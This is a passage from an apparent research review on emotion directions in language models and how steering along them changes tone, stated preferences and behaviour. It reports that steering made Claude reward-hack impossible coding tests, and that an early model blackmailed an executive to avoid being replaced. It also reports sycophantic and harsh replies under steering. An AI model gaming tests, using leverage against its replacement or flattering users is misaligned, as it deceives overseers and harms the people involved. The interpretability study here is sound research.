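*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) comes closest to studying authority. It used probes to find a direction for whether a model obeys the developer or the user when their instructions conflict. Strong steering towards one side sometimes produced replies that passed the automatic check but were distorted. In one, an instruction to write in the present tense led to odd talk about the future. Even successful steering would only show how the model chooses between instructions in one kind of prompt. That may have little to do with how it represents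 a manager and an employee in a story.

### Swapping who trusts whom

The name swap described earlier can expose a probe that detects only the topic of trust. But if "Anna trusts Ben" and "Ben trusts Anna" get different scores, the probe might still be responding to which name comes first. The work on binding shows that models represent order. A better test uses four sentences made from exactly the same words. The table shows the score each hypothesis predicts for "Anna trusts Ben", with +1 for yes and −1 for no.

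| Sentence | Topic of trust | Which name comes first | Which verb comes first | Who trusts whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna trusts Ben, but Ben distrusts Anna. | Same for all | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ben trusts Anna, but Anna distrusts Ben. | Same for all | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Ben distrusts Anna, but Anna trusts Ben. | Same for all | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Anna distrusts Ben, but Ben trusts Anna. | Same for all | +1 | −1 | −1 |

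On the top two sentences alone, the name hypothesis and the relation hypothesis predict the same scores, so a simple swap can't separate them. Across all four sentences, every hypothesis predicts a different pattern. A researcher can measure the contribution of the relation by adding the two scores where Anna trusts Ben, subtracting the other two and dividing by four. If the scores are 1.4, −0.6, 0.6 and −1.4, in the order of the table, the relation contributes

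$$\frac{1.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1.4}{4} = 1.0$$

The same calculation gives 0.4 for the order of the verbs and 0 for the order of the names. This invented probe mostly tracks who trusts whom and, to a lesser extent, the order of the verbs.

The relation column is the product of the two order columns. As with Noor's beliefs, a linear probe that could only add the two kinds of order would get at most 75% of the sentences right. A higher score on new names would show that the model had already combined the two kinds of order.

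The activations should come from a neutral sentence that follows all four versions, such as "They share an office", so that the words at the point of measurement are identical too. The probe should also work on sentences without any trust words, such as one in which Anna gives Ben her house keys while he keeps his locked away. Debnath and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check whether their vector for Katherine's trust in Alice gives lower scores to the stories in which Alice trusts Katherine. Since the wording of those stories varies freely, the result would not rule out an effect of word order.

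## What happens when emotion directions are steered

Steering can test whether a model uses the emotion information that probes find, which probing alone does not show. Steering may change a model's tone, its stated preferences or its actions, such as whether it cheats on a task, and evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others. Tone should be the easiest to shift, because emotion directions directly make emotional words more likely.

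### Tone

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude "How does he feel?" and had it continue from "He feels" while they added one of 12 emotion vectors at strength 0.5, meaning the vector was half as long as the average residual stream activation. Each vector made its own emotion word more likely and the other emotion words less likely. The effects were less specific when they asked "How do you feel?" For example, the "desperate" vector also made "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous" more likely. Both questions practically call for an emotion word, so these results show little more than that the vectors make the matching words more likely.

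A third question, "What just happened?", tested whether steering would make Claude describe events like those in the stories the vectors came from. Claude made up no such events and replied, as it did without steering, that the conversation had only just begun. The vectors therefore seem to contain little information about the stories' plots, at least when the prompt doesn't encourage Claude to make up events.

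Jeong steered nine open models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, for example to turn an aggressive text calm or a neutral one hostile. A separate emotion classifier found the expected shift in 37 of 40 scenarios. This is better evidence than Jeong's other measure, the rise in activation along the steered direction, because adding a vector raises the activation along it whatever the vector represents. But calm is not one of the classifier's seven categories. When Jeong steered GPT-2 from aggressive to calm, the classifier's probability for anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 and its probability for joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. The text clearly became less angry, but the classifier can't show whether it became calm or cheerful.

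Choi and Weber gave LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct the prompt "Write one sentence." and steered it at three of its 80 layers along the weight vector of a logistic regression probe that separates joy from anger. In a variant, they combined a direction toward neutral with one from neutral to the target emotion, hoping to stay closer to activations that the model normally produces. Three people rated the pleasantness and coherence of 80 sentences from 1 to 10, without knowing how the model had been steered.

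| Steering | Pleasantness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Towards joy, directly | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Towards joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
| Towards anger, directly | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Towards anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

The raters agreed closely, and sentences steered toward joy were rated far more pleasant than those steered toward anger. But the experiment had no unsteered sentences, and a model free to write any sentence may well write something pleasant anyway, so some of the high score for joy could be the model's default. With direct steering toward anger, fewer than half the words were recognisable English, and about 40% of those were expletives. This text is unpleasant, but it isn't much like what an angry person would write.

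The result shows that a probe's own weights can steer tone strongly. In work on truth, such weights often steered less effectively than the difference of means. Choi and Weber did not compare the two methods, so their experiment does not show whether the same gap exists for emotions.

### From directions to circuits

A direction summarises what many model components write into the residual stream. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual components. They wrote 160 neutral everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reply to all 480 descriptions in six different emotions. For each description, they subtracted the average activation over the six replies from the activation for each reply. Because all six replies respond to the same text, this cancels the events as well as the topic, which is a tighter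 control than the one in the Claude stories. It does not cancel the instruction, such as "Always reply in anger", so the direction may represent an order to write in a certain style.

They then removed the instruction and added the directions at ten middle layers. On new scenarios, 91.22% of the replies had the intended tone, with rates from 67.71% for surprise to 99.58% for happiness. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies on their style, regardless of whether the events they described were pleasant.

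To find the circuit for an emotion, one study ranked the neurons in each layer by how strongly they push the activations along that emotion's direction. It ranked attention heads by switching them off one at a time and measuring how far the activation along the direction fell. Removing the top two to four neurons per layer lowered this activation sharply, while removing many more had comparatively little further effect. This pattern is partly a result of the method, which selected neurons for their contribution to the direction.

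Adding emotion-specific activity to the selected neurons and attention heads, without any emotion instruction in the prompt, gave 99.65% of generated replies the intended tone, including every reply meant to express surprise. The neurons selected for different emotions overlapped by only about 6% and the heads by about 45%, which suggests that the model produces different emotions with mostly separate neurons and partly shared heads.

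It is less clear that circuits beat directions in general, because the comparison used one fixed strength for the directions and another strength might have narrowed the gap. Simply instructing the model to use an emotion also worked 98.96% of the time. The circuit method did worse on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though Wang and colleagues doubled the intervention's strength there. The table shows the percentage of replies with the intended tone.

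| Method | Anger | Sadness | Fear | Disgust | Happiness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 95.8 | 87.3 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| Direction | 0.6 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| Circuit | 18.3 | 56.7 | 40.6 | 100.0 | 86.7 | 94.8 |

Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes Qwen resist being steered toward negative emotions. If so, the resistance is selective, since the model expresses all four negative emotions on request and the circuit produced disgust every time. A badly chosen layer or strength could also explain the failures, but then it is unclear why happiness and surprise still worked. The evidence for the selected heads is also weaker in Qwen. Switching off one random head per layer lowered the emotion score by 129, compared with 62 to 153 for the top-ranked heads.

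### How much steering a model can take

A *dose-response curve* plots an outcome against steering strength. If a direction controls an emotion, stronger steering should produce more of that emotion over some range. A steady increase is less likely to occur by chance than a single good result. The curve also shows the strength at which the text starts to degrade.

The emotion in the output does not always change gradually as steering gets stronger. In GPT-2, almost the whole change from anger to joy happened between strengths 0.01 and 0.02. Jeong had the models always choose the most probable next word, so stronger steering can shift the probabilities without changing any word. Once a different word becomes the most probable, the model continues from that word, and everything after it can change too.

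Jeong measured the breakdown with *perplexity*, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. The table gives the perplexity of the output from five models without instruction training.

| Model | Strength 0.005 | Strength 0.05 | Jeong's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | Coherent |
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.8 | 5.0 | Coherent |
| Gemma-3-1B | 39.8 | 25.1 | Repetitive |
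| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.8 | 958.8 | Broken |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Broken |

Perplexity is useful for detecting the broken text in the last two rows, but not for detecting repetition. In those two rows, Qwen also switched to Chinese words related to the emotion, such as "invade" under hostile steering. Gemma-3 repeated words, as in "contentment contentment", which is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. Perplexity dropped even more for Gemma-2, which Jeong classifies as coherent. Someone therefore has to read the output, because low perplexity doesn't distinguish good text from repetitive text.

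Steering strengths are also hard to compare between studies that steer at different numbers of layers. The tests of Claude's tone used a strength of 0.5 at a single layer, while Jeong used 0.05 at every layer. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, so if activations had the same length throughout, Jeong's additions would total 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 times that length.

### Stated preferences

To test whether emotion vectors affect what a model says it prefers, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose from every pair of activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They didn't need a judge because they only compared the model's scores for the answers A and B.

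They turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. On the usual scale, the chance that activity A beats activity B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374 and defrauding the elderly 583.

Researchers first asked Claude how it would feel about each of 64 activities and measured the emotion vectors on the words describing the activity. Across activities, the "blissful" measurement correlated at 0.71 with the Elo rating calculated from Claude's choices between them, and the "hostile" measurement correlated at −0.74. The researchers then added a vector to the descriptions of only half the activities and repeated all the choices. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding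 "hostile" lowered them by 303. With changes of that size, an activity that Claude had chosen over a rival half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added.

The experiment steered with 35 emotion vectors. The better a vector's reading had predicted preference, the more steering with it changed preference, with a correlation of 0.85. Steering raised the ratings for some emotions and lowered them for others, by amounts that followed from the earlier measurement. One successful vector would be much weaker evidence, because "blissful", for example, might have raised the ratings only because any disturbance makes an activity stand out. A general disturbance would have pushed the ratings the same way whichever emotion was added. Few experiments on truth have tested whether readings predict steering effects across a whole set of related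 directions.

Still, pleasantness alone could produce the same correlation. Suppose that each emotion vector has the form

$$v_e = a_e u + r_e$$

where $u$ is the valence direction, $a_e$ is how pleasant the emotion is, and $r_e$ is everything specific to it, such as what distinguishes bliss from pride. If Claude's choices depend only on $u$, then both the predictive power of the reading and the effect of steering increase with $a_e$. The 35 vectors would line up well even if $r_e$ did nothing, and they would amount to one finding about valence repeated 35 times. Sofroniew and colleagues found that valence does explain much of the pattern. An emotion's valence, as rated by a language model, correlated at 0.76 with how its reading tracked preference. A sharper test would compare equally pleasant emotions, or remove $u$ and steer with $r_e$ alone.

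Steering at 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, may also have kept Claude from recognizing the activities. When Claude was asked to describe them, steering with "blissful" at 0.3 led it to call defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore reflect Claude's failure to recognize an activity rather than a greater liking for it.

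For "blissful" and "hostile", the readings correlated with preference about equally well at all layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Correlation at a layer therefore did not show that the model's choices depended on the direction there. The version of the model without assistant training showed the same link between reading and steering (0.87), so the link probably comes from learning to predict human text.

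### Cheating and blackmail

Steering can also change how a model carries out a task. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and measured how often it used *reward hacking*, which means passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose. They steered Claude with the vectors for "desperate" and "calm", at strengths from −0.1 to +0.1. Claude hacked about 5% of the time with "desperate" subtracted (−0.1) and about 70% of the time with it added (+0.1). For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range.

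One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python can. The lists in the tests were evenly spaced, so a formula could give their sums at once. Claude hacked this task 30% of the time without steering, always when steered with the "desperate" direction at +0.05, and never at −0.05. In one steered run, it checked ten numbers in the list and then applied the formula, which would give wrong totals for other lists without an error.

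When Claude cheated under steering towards "desperate", its reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. When "calm" was subtracted instead, Claude also cheated, but it wrote in capital letters and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat. The same conduct can therefore come with or without an emotional tone, and someone who checked only the wording would have missed the effect of "desperate". That effect is also harder to explain by saying that the vector merely favours certain words. The opposite results for "desperate" and "calm" are evidence against general disruption, though a random vector of the same size would test that more directly.

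In a second scenario, Claude was a company's email assistant and learned from the inbox that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final one too readily recognised the scenario as a test. This early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering, in 72% with "desperate" at +0.05, and in none with "desperate" at −0.05 or "calm" at +0.05.

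Adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector both reduced blackmail, so valence can't explain this result, though it might explain the preferences. A vector that is active during a behaviour also doesn't necessarily cause it. The vector for deflected anger became active while Claude was drafting a blackmail email in measured language, but steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on the blackmail rate.

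The blackmail results also show that a dose-response curve depends on what researchers count. Adding the "angry" direction raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, Claude told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten. This behavior was arguably worse, but it didn't count as blackmail, so the measured rate went down.

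### Warmth, agreement and harshness

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude in conversations where users make implausible claims, and scored the replies for sycophancy and needless harshness. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the replies more sycophantic, while subtracting it made them less sycophantic but harsher.

In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely disagreed, suggested a way to test the idea and took the user's fear seriously. When steered toward "loving" at strength +0.1, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes. When steered away from "loving" (−0.1), it disagreed more bluntly. When steered away from "calm" (−0.1), it swore and told the user in capitals to see a psychiatrist immediately.

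Claude can be warm without agreeing, since its unsteered reply was both kind and honest. The trade-off appears when the model is steered along these particular directions, and the stories used to compute them may explain it. In one of the stories for "loving", a man overhears his partner's secret phone calls, holds her close and offers her whatever she needs. If loving characters in the stories usually accept what others do, the average over those stories contains acceptance as well as warmth.

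If the "loving" vector is $w + k\,a$, where $w$ is warmth, $a$ is agreement and $k$ is positive, then adding it raises both and subtracting it lowers both. No steering strength can therefore produce a warm reply that disagrees. Separating the two would require stories in which warm people disagree and cold people agree, and probably separate directions for the different parts of sycophancy. Even that might fail if warmth leads to agreement in later layers.

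The way replies are scored may also contribute to the trade-off. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a reply as overly supportive when it praises a user's anti-ageing routine and then gently argues against the claim that it works. If a friendly opening counts towards sycophancy, warmth will raise the score even when the model still disagrees with the user. Adding the "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" direction raised harshness but had mixed effects on sycophancy. Harshness and sycophancy are therefore not just opposite ends of one scale, and it may be possible to change one without the other.

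### Subtracting an emotion is not the reverse of adding it

Steering equally hard in both directions can change a rate by unequal amounts because rates can't fall below zero. In the blackmail scenario, adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, while subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the scale used in logistic regression, the increase was from −1.27 to 0.94, a change of 2.21. An equal decrease would give −3.48, or a rate of 3%, which is close to the observed 0%. The steering may therefore have been nearly symmetrical despite the unequal changes in percentage points.

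The opposite of an emotion is also poorly defined. Claude's vectors measure each emotion against the average of all of them, so subtracting "sad" moves the model towards whatever is least like sadness, not towards having no emotion. In one test, a man whose grandmother has just died tells a friend, "I'm really excited about this." Subtracting "nervous" raised the rate of blackmail. In the transcripts, Claude became confident and voiced few of the moral doubts that it normally expresses even when it goes on to blackmail someone, which may explain the increase. A researcher who expected less nervousness to mean more calm would have predicted less blackmail.

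Finally, steering in one direction may disrupt a model's output more than steering in the opposite direction. In the experiment with human raters, direct steering towards joy and towards anger used the same axis and strength with opposite signs, yet coherence was 8.68 for joy and 2.47 for anger. Choi and Weber suggest that steering towards anger moved the activations outside the range that later layers can process, perhaps because training had suppressed negative emotions. Truth directions can also have uneven effects. In Marks and Tegmark's 70B model, the direction found by logistic regression worked better for steering towards false than towards true.

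## Matched comparisons that test what the steering effect is due to

When steering with the "desperate" vector makes Claude cheat more often, desperation is only one possible explanation. Any vector of the same size might have the same effect, or any vector for an unpleasant emotion might. The vector might also make certain words more likely, and those words might change the model's answer. Or steering might make the model write something emotional, which then influences its later behavior. A *matched control* can test such explanations one at a time. It matches the real intervention in a chosen respect, such as size, but lacks the target variable, here desperation.

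### Pushes of the same size

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) tested a valence direction by *ablation*, which removes a direction instead of adding one. Radwan subtracted the part of the activation along the valence direction at every layer and token, then had the model classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, where it dropped to chance level. Removing a random direction lowered accuracy by less than one point on average in each model.

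This comparison matches the number of directions removed, but not the size of the change. Activations in the Llama model have 4,096 entries, so a random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length on average. The valence direction comes from real text and may account for far more. If so, removing it would disturb the model more than removing a random direction, regardless of what it represents.

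Khan and colleagues matched the *energy* of the change, which is its squared length divided by the squared length of the original activation, averaged over the tokens of a text. They worked at one middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B and removed the whole subspace that their eight emotion directions span. Each direction is one emotion's average minus the average of the other seven. The eight therefore sum to zero and span at most seven dimensions. If $Ph$ is the part of an activation $h$ that lies in this subspace, then

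$$h' = h - \beta\,Ph$$

removes all of it when $\beta = 1$ and half of it when $\beta = 0.5$.

Full removal lowered accuracy on positive and negative tweets by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one. Random seven-dimensional subspaces cost only 0.78 and 0.46 points. But removing the emotion subspace changed 4.66% and 8.10% of the energy, while removing a random one changed 0.77% and 0.35%. The matched version works as follows:

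1. Remove a random seven-dimensional subspace completely and record the energy of the change for each text.
2. For the same text, remove the emotion subspace only partly, with $\beta$ set so that the energy is the same. (Khan and colleagues find $\beta$ by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, 16 times per text.)
3. Measure the model's accuracy after each removal and subtract one from the other. The difference is the *excess loss*.
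4. Repeat with 50 random subspaces and average the results.

Energy is proportional to $\beta^2$, so the averages above imply a typical $\beta$ of about $\sqrt{0.77/4.66} = 0.41$ in the smaller model and $\sqrt{0.35/8.10} = 0.21$ in the larger one. The matched test therefore removes only a fraction of the emotion component, so we should expect only a small effect.

| Model and texts | Accuracy, nothing removed | Random subspace removed | Emotion subspace removed, same energy | Excess loss (points) | Corrected p-value |
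|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 87.17% | 86.39% | 84.00% | 2.39 | 0.002 |
| 3B, tweets | 87.50% | 87.04% | 85.94% | 1.10 | 0.042 |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 90.00% | 89.81% | 89.15% | 0.66 | 0.298 |
| 3B, film reviews | 81.67% | 81.70% | 81.14% | 0.57 | 0.110 |

Khan and colleagues ran these four tests and four more in which they had removed variation found in neutral text from the directions. If eight independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about a third. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven and so on. After the correction, all four results on tweets stay below 0.05, but none of the four on film reviews does.

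Each test used 600 texts, so an excess loss of 2.39 points is about 14 tweets and one of 0.66 is about 4 reviews. For the larger model on tweets, a second correction for multiple tests gives an interval that includes zero. The researchers had also looked at these tweets earlier in the project, and they call the analysis exploratory. The size of the disturbance probably doesn't explain the whole effect on tweets, at least in the smaller model, but it might on film reviews. Nobody has checked how much of Radwan's 37 points would remain after energy matching.

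Matching for size can also understate the real direction's effect. Khan and colleagues steered the 3B model on tweets, with every steering vector scaled to 5% of the activation's length. Their raw valence direction moved the balance between "positive" and "negative" by 0.28, while the strongest of 50 random directions moved it by 0.59. Removing the main axis of variation in neutral text from the valence direction raised its effect to 1.21. That axis accounts for over 99% of the variance in neutral text at this layer, so most of the raw direction's length was probably irrelevant to sentiment. A researcher who tested only the raw direction would have concluded that valence steering doesn't work in this model.

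The outcome measure also has to be specific. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) compared steered and unsteered text from three models, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. An empathy direction gave similarities of 0.86, 0.78 and 0.78, and random directions of the same length gave 0.84, 0.82 and 0.79. How much the text changes therefore depends on how strongly the model is steered. One of the study's empathy scores did depend on the direction, even when the directions had the same length.

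### Valence or the named emotion

A comparison with random directions can't show whether an effect comes from a particular emotion or from pleasantness in general. In Khan and colleagues' models, the emotion subspace contains 57% to 59% of the squared length of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets, while a random subspace contains about 1%. The excess loss may therefore come from removing positive or negative sentiment, and Khan and colleagues say their results do not establish a "uniquely emotional mechanism".

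Fear and anger are a useful pair because both are unpleasant and intense, yet in people fear tends to discourage risk and anger tends to encourage it. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B choices such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, and without any emotional intervention the model nearly always took the option with the higher average payoff. When a prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, and when a prompt told it to feel anger, it gambled even when the gamble had the lower average payoff. Steering moved its choices in the same human-like directions, but less strongly and less reliably.

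Fear and anger had opposite effects, which neither valence nor arousal alone predicts, so this is the best evidence that the particular emotion can matter. It doesn't settle whether the fear direction represents an emotion or a belief about frightened people. In one example, the model reasons under a fear prompt that gambling would pay, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. Steering instead gave the reasoning a frightened tone, which makes deliberate role-play less likely under steering.

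*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested fear in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images. The model examined photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes and rated each building green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. Zhou computed a fear direction from photographs of emotional scenes, excluding images of disasters and damaged buildings, and fixed its strength before using it on the building task.

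Steering could make the model call more buildings unsafe in two ways. It could help the model tell unsafe buildings from the rest, or it could lower the amount of evidence the model requires. Signal detection theory separates these. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe buildings rated red, $F$ the share of other buildings rated red, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

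$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $d'$ measures discrimination and a high $c$ means that the model demands a lot of evidence. Without steering, the model rated 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings red and none of the other 28. Since $z(0)$ is infinite, Zhou adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, which gives $H = 10.5/38 = 0.276$ and $F = 0.5/29 = 0.017$. The corresponding $z$ values are −0.59 and −2.11, so $d' = 1.52$ and $c = 1.35$.

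| Steering | Unsafe buildings rated red (of 37) | Other buildings rated red (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction, same length | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Adding fear made the model much more likely to call a building unsafe but did not improve its ability to tell unsafe buildings from safe ones. The random direction reduced discrimination slightly more than fear did, so adding any vector of this size may reduce it. The random direction also lowered $c$ by 0.45, about 30% of the change under fear. Zhou tried only one random direction at this strength. At double the strength, the most effective of five random directions raised the share of unsafe buildings rated red by 11 points, compared with 62 for fear.

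A happiness direction of the same kind added only one unsafe building to the ten. This rules out the possibility that any emotion would produce the effect, though any unpleasant emotion still might. Zhou had planned to use sadness for this comparison, but every positive strength tested made the model label nearly all the emotional photographs as sad, so none was usable. A simpler interpretation is that the fear direction represents danger in a picture, not fear. Frightening photographs usually show something dangerous, and a model that detects more danger will call more buildings unsafe without using any emotion concept.

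A direction can have more effect than random directions and still produce a different emotion from the one it is labelled with. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) steered Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, towards anger, happiness, sadness and surprise. Moshi read out 720 neutral sentences with the words fixed, so only its delivery could change. A separate classifier then judged the emotion in the voice. Four random directions had little effect. The sadness direction worked, but the anger direction produced speech that the classifier scored at 0.33 for happiness and 0.18 for anger. Under the surprise direction, the scores were 0.46 for happiness and 0.14 for surprise.

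The anger, happiness and surprise directions were nearly interchangeable. When Kuli computed directions separately from two halves of the ten recorded speakers, the cosine between the two anger directions was 0.65, and between anger and surprise it was 0.60. The model does represent some differences between the three emotions, since a probe picked the right one about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third by chance. But the difference of means mostly captured something all three share, perhaps high arousal.

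Removing half of the shared component raised the anger score from 0.18 to 0.29, above the score for happiness. Removing all of it reduced the anger score to 0.02. For surprise, removing any of it made the result worse. Expressing anger evidently depends on the shared component.

*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) checked the emotion names more directly by steering small Qwen2.5 models at one layer at a time, 88 layers in total, and asking them which of seven labels described their current state. At the best strength for each emotion, the intended label ranked first at 29 layers each for anger and happiness, but at only 7 each for fear and disgust. If a model steered toward "fear" picks another label, a later change in its decisions would be hard to attribute to fear. The check is easy to run, but it relies on the model's choice of an emotion word,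 which is what an emotion direction most readily influences.

### Shifted word probabilities

Sun and colleagues propose that emotion steering works largely by changing the probability of certain words, which they call *lexical mediation*. Some behaviours have characteristic words, such as "sure" at the start of a compliant reply. If these words lie towards the pleasant or intense side of the model's emotion space, steering in that direction directly makes them more likely. Once the model has written one, the rest of the reply tends to follow from it.

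For tone, this is close to what we would expect from steering an emotion direction anyway. Sun and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 130 neutral prompts and had an automatic rater score the replies on a five-point scale. At the highest strength they tried, the most pleasant steering raised valence by 0.75 from a baseline of 3.05, and the most unpleasant lowered it by 0.73. On other prompts, steering towards unpleasantness at that strength made between 84% and 94% of the outputs abnormal, so the drop of 0.73 may partly reflect broken text.

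Their results on sycophancy are more surprising. They counted how often the model's answer to a multiple-choice question matched an opinion the user had just stated. On questions about politics, lowering arousal cut the rate from 78% to 61%, and raising it increased the rate to 84%. On a survey of opinions about language technology, lowering arousal cut the rate from 97% to 84%. On philosophy questions, the rate stayed between 65% and 71%. Valence had less regular effects. Steering towards unpleasantness cut the rate on political questions to 47%, but steering in either direction lowered it on the technology survey, to 91% and 85%.

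Steering along nine random directions had little effect, so the strength of the steering doesn't explain these changes. Three of the nine lay in the same plane as valence and arousal, so each was a mixture of the two, and it is odd that they also had little effect.

Sun and colleagues' direct evidence for lexical mediation is that refusals became much rarer when they froze the scores of a few signature words, but not when they froze those of random words. They describe no such test for sycophancy, which is harder to explain this way because a direction that favours certain words favours them on every question, while the answer that agrees with the user changes from one question to the next.

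Suppose the agreeing answer is A on half the questions and B on the other half, and the model agrees 78% of the time on both. Its log-odds of agreeing are $\ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27$. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of A, agreement rises to 91% where A agrees with the user and falls to 57% where B does, for an average of 74%. Favouring B by the same amount gives the same average, so a fixed preference for either answer lowers sycophancy. This resembles the effect of valence on the technology survey, but it can't produce the rise to 84% under higher arousal. For that, the effect of steering must depend on what the user said.

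Lexical mediation could still explain part of the effect if the agreeing answers tend to use the same words, such as "agree", or if the model goes through an unstated "yes" before choosing a letter. In Kuli's experiment, Moshi's delivery changed even though its words were fixed, so an emotion direction can alter expression without altering word choice. It does alter which units of sound the model produces, however, and these might have emotional associations of their own. Sun and colleagues do not claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism.

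### Reactions to the model's own text

If a model writes a gloomy paragraph under steering and later makes a gloomy choice without it, the model may only be responding to the paragraph, which is still in the conversation. In Zhou's experiment, nearly all of the effect of fear steering came through text written under steering. The model wrote a description of each building, then used it to choose a rating. Steering only while the model wrote the description produced 94.4% of the increase in the number of unsafe buildings rated red. Steering only during the rating, with the description and all other text identical to the unsteered run, produced 5.6%, or one building.

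Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to measure how much of the steering effect remains when differences in the text can't explain it. The experiment relies on the *KV cache*, where a transformer stores the two vectors, a key and a value, that each attention layer computes for every token. The model reuses these vectors when it processes later tokens instead of recomputing them. If steering is on while the model reads a passage, the cache differs from that of an unsteered run even though every word is the same.

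In each session, the model visits two "zones" with arbitrary labels, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. It visits each one six times and writes a few sentences about every visit. The researchers steer along a valence direction during all the visits to one zone, chosen at random, and not during visits to the other. Then they switch the steering off and ask which zone the model wants to continue in. The outcome is the *choice margin*

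$$m = \ln p(\text{steered zone}) - \ln p(\text{other zone})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each label.

Berg and Kaiser steered the model while it wrote its descriptions, then had it reread the finished transcript without steering. The margin was still higher when positive steering during the writing had been stronger, so models react to their own emotional text. Keeping the original cache instead of rereading the text raised the margin further, which suggests that steering also has an effect through the cache that isn't visible in the text.

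They isolated the hidden route by having the model write all twelve descriptions without steering, then process this fixed transcript again with steering on only during the visits to one zone. In one session, printed in full, the margin for the steered zone was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with it, which raised the odds of choosing that zone from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1. The model would have picked that zone either way, so steering only strengthened its preference here.

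The effect was robust in five of the seven open models tested: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. It was not robust in Gemma-3-27B or in Qwen3-32B, which is larger than Qwen3-14B, so model size alone doesn't determine whether the effect is robust. Steered and unsteered descriptions gave similar estimates of the hidden effect, with detectable differences of 11% to 16% in three models.

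Steering might simply make a zone more noticeable, or its label more likely as an output. To test this, Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather *avoid*. Let $v$ be the effect of valence and $s$ a general pull towards naming the steered zone. The margin then changes by $v + s$ on the "continue" question and by $-v + s$ on the "avoid" question. Half the difference,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(v + s) - (-v + s)] = v$$

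leaves only valence. The effect reversed under the "avoid" question in every model that had shown it under "continue". On the combined measure, valence beat the strongest of 24 random directions of the same length in all seven models, which would happen by luck in a given model one time in 25. In Qwen3-32B this came entirely from the "avoid" question, and in Gemma-3-27B the effect shrank at the highest strengths.

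Random directions have no meaning that the model could act on, so Berg and Kaiser also tested three that do: indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow. In the five models with a robust effect, these directions changed the model's choice less than valence did. Some also shifted the choice the same way whether they were added or subtracted, as would happen if the model tended to avoid any disturbance.

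Two other checks make it unlikely that steering changed what the model remembered about the zones. In five models, the ability to repeat an earlier description word for word stayed about the same at every steering strength. The effect also appeared even when the visits consisted only of the zone's label and an empty reply.

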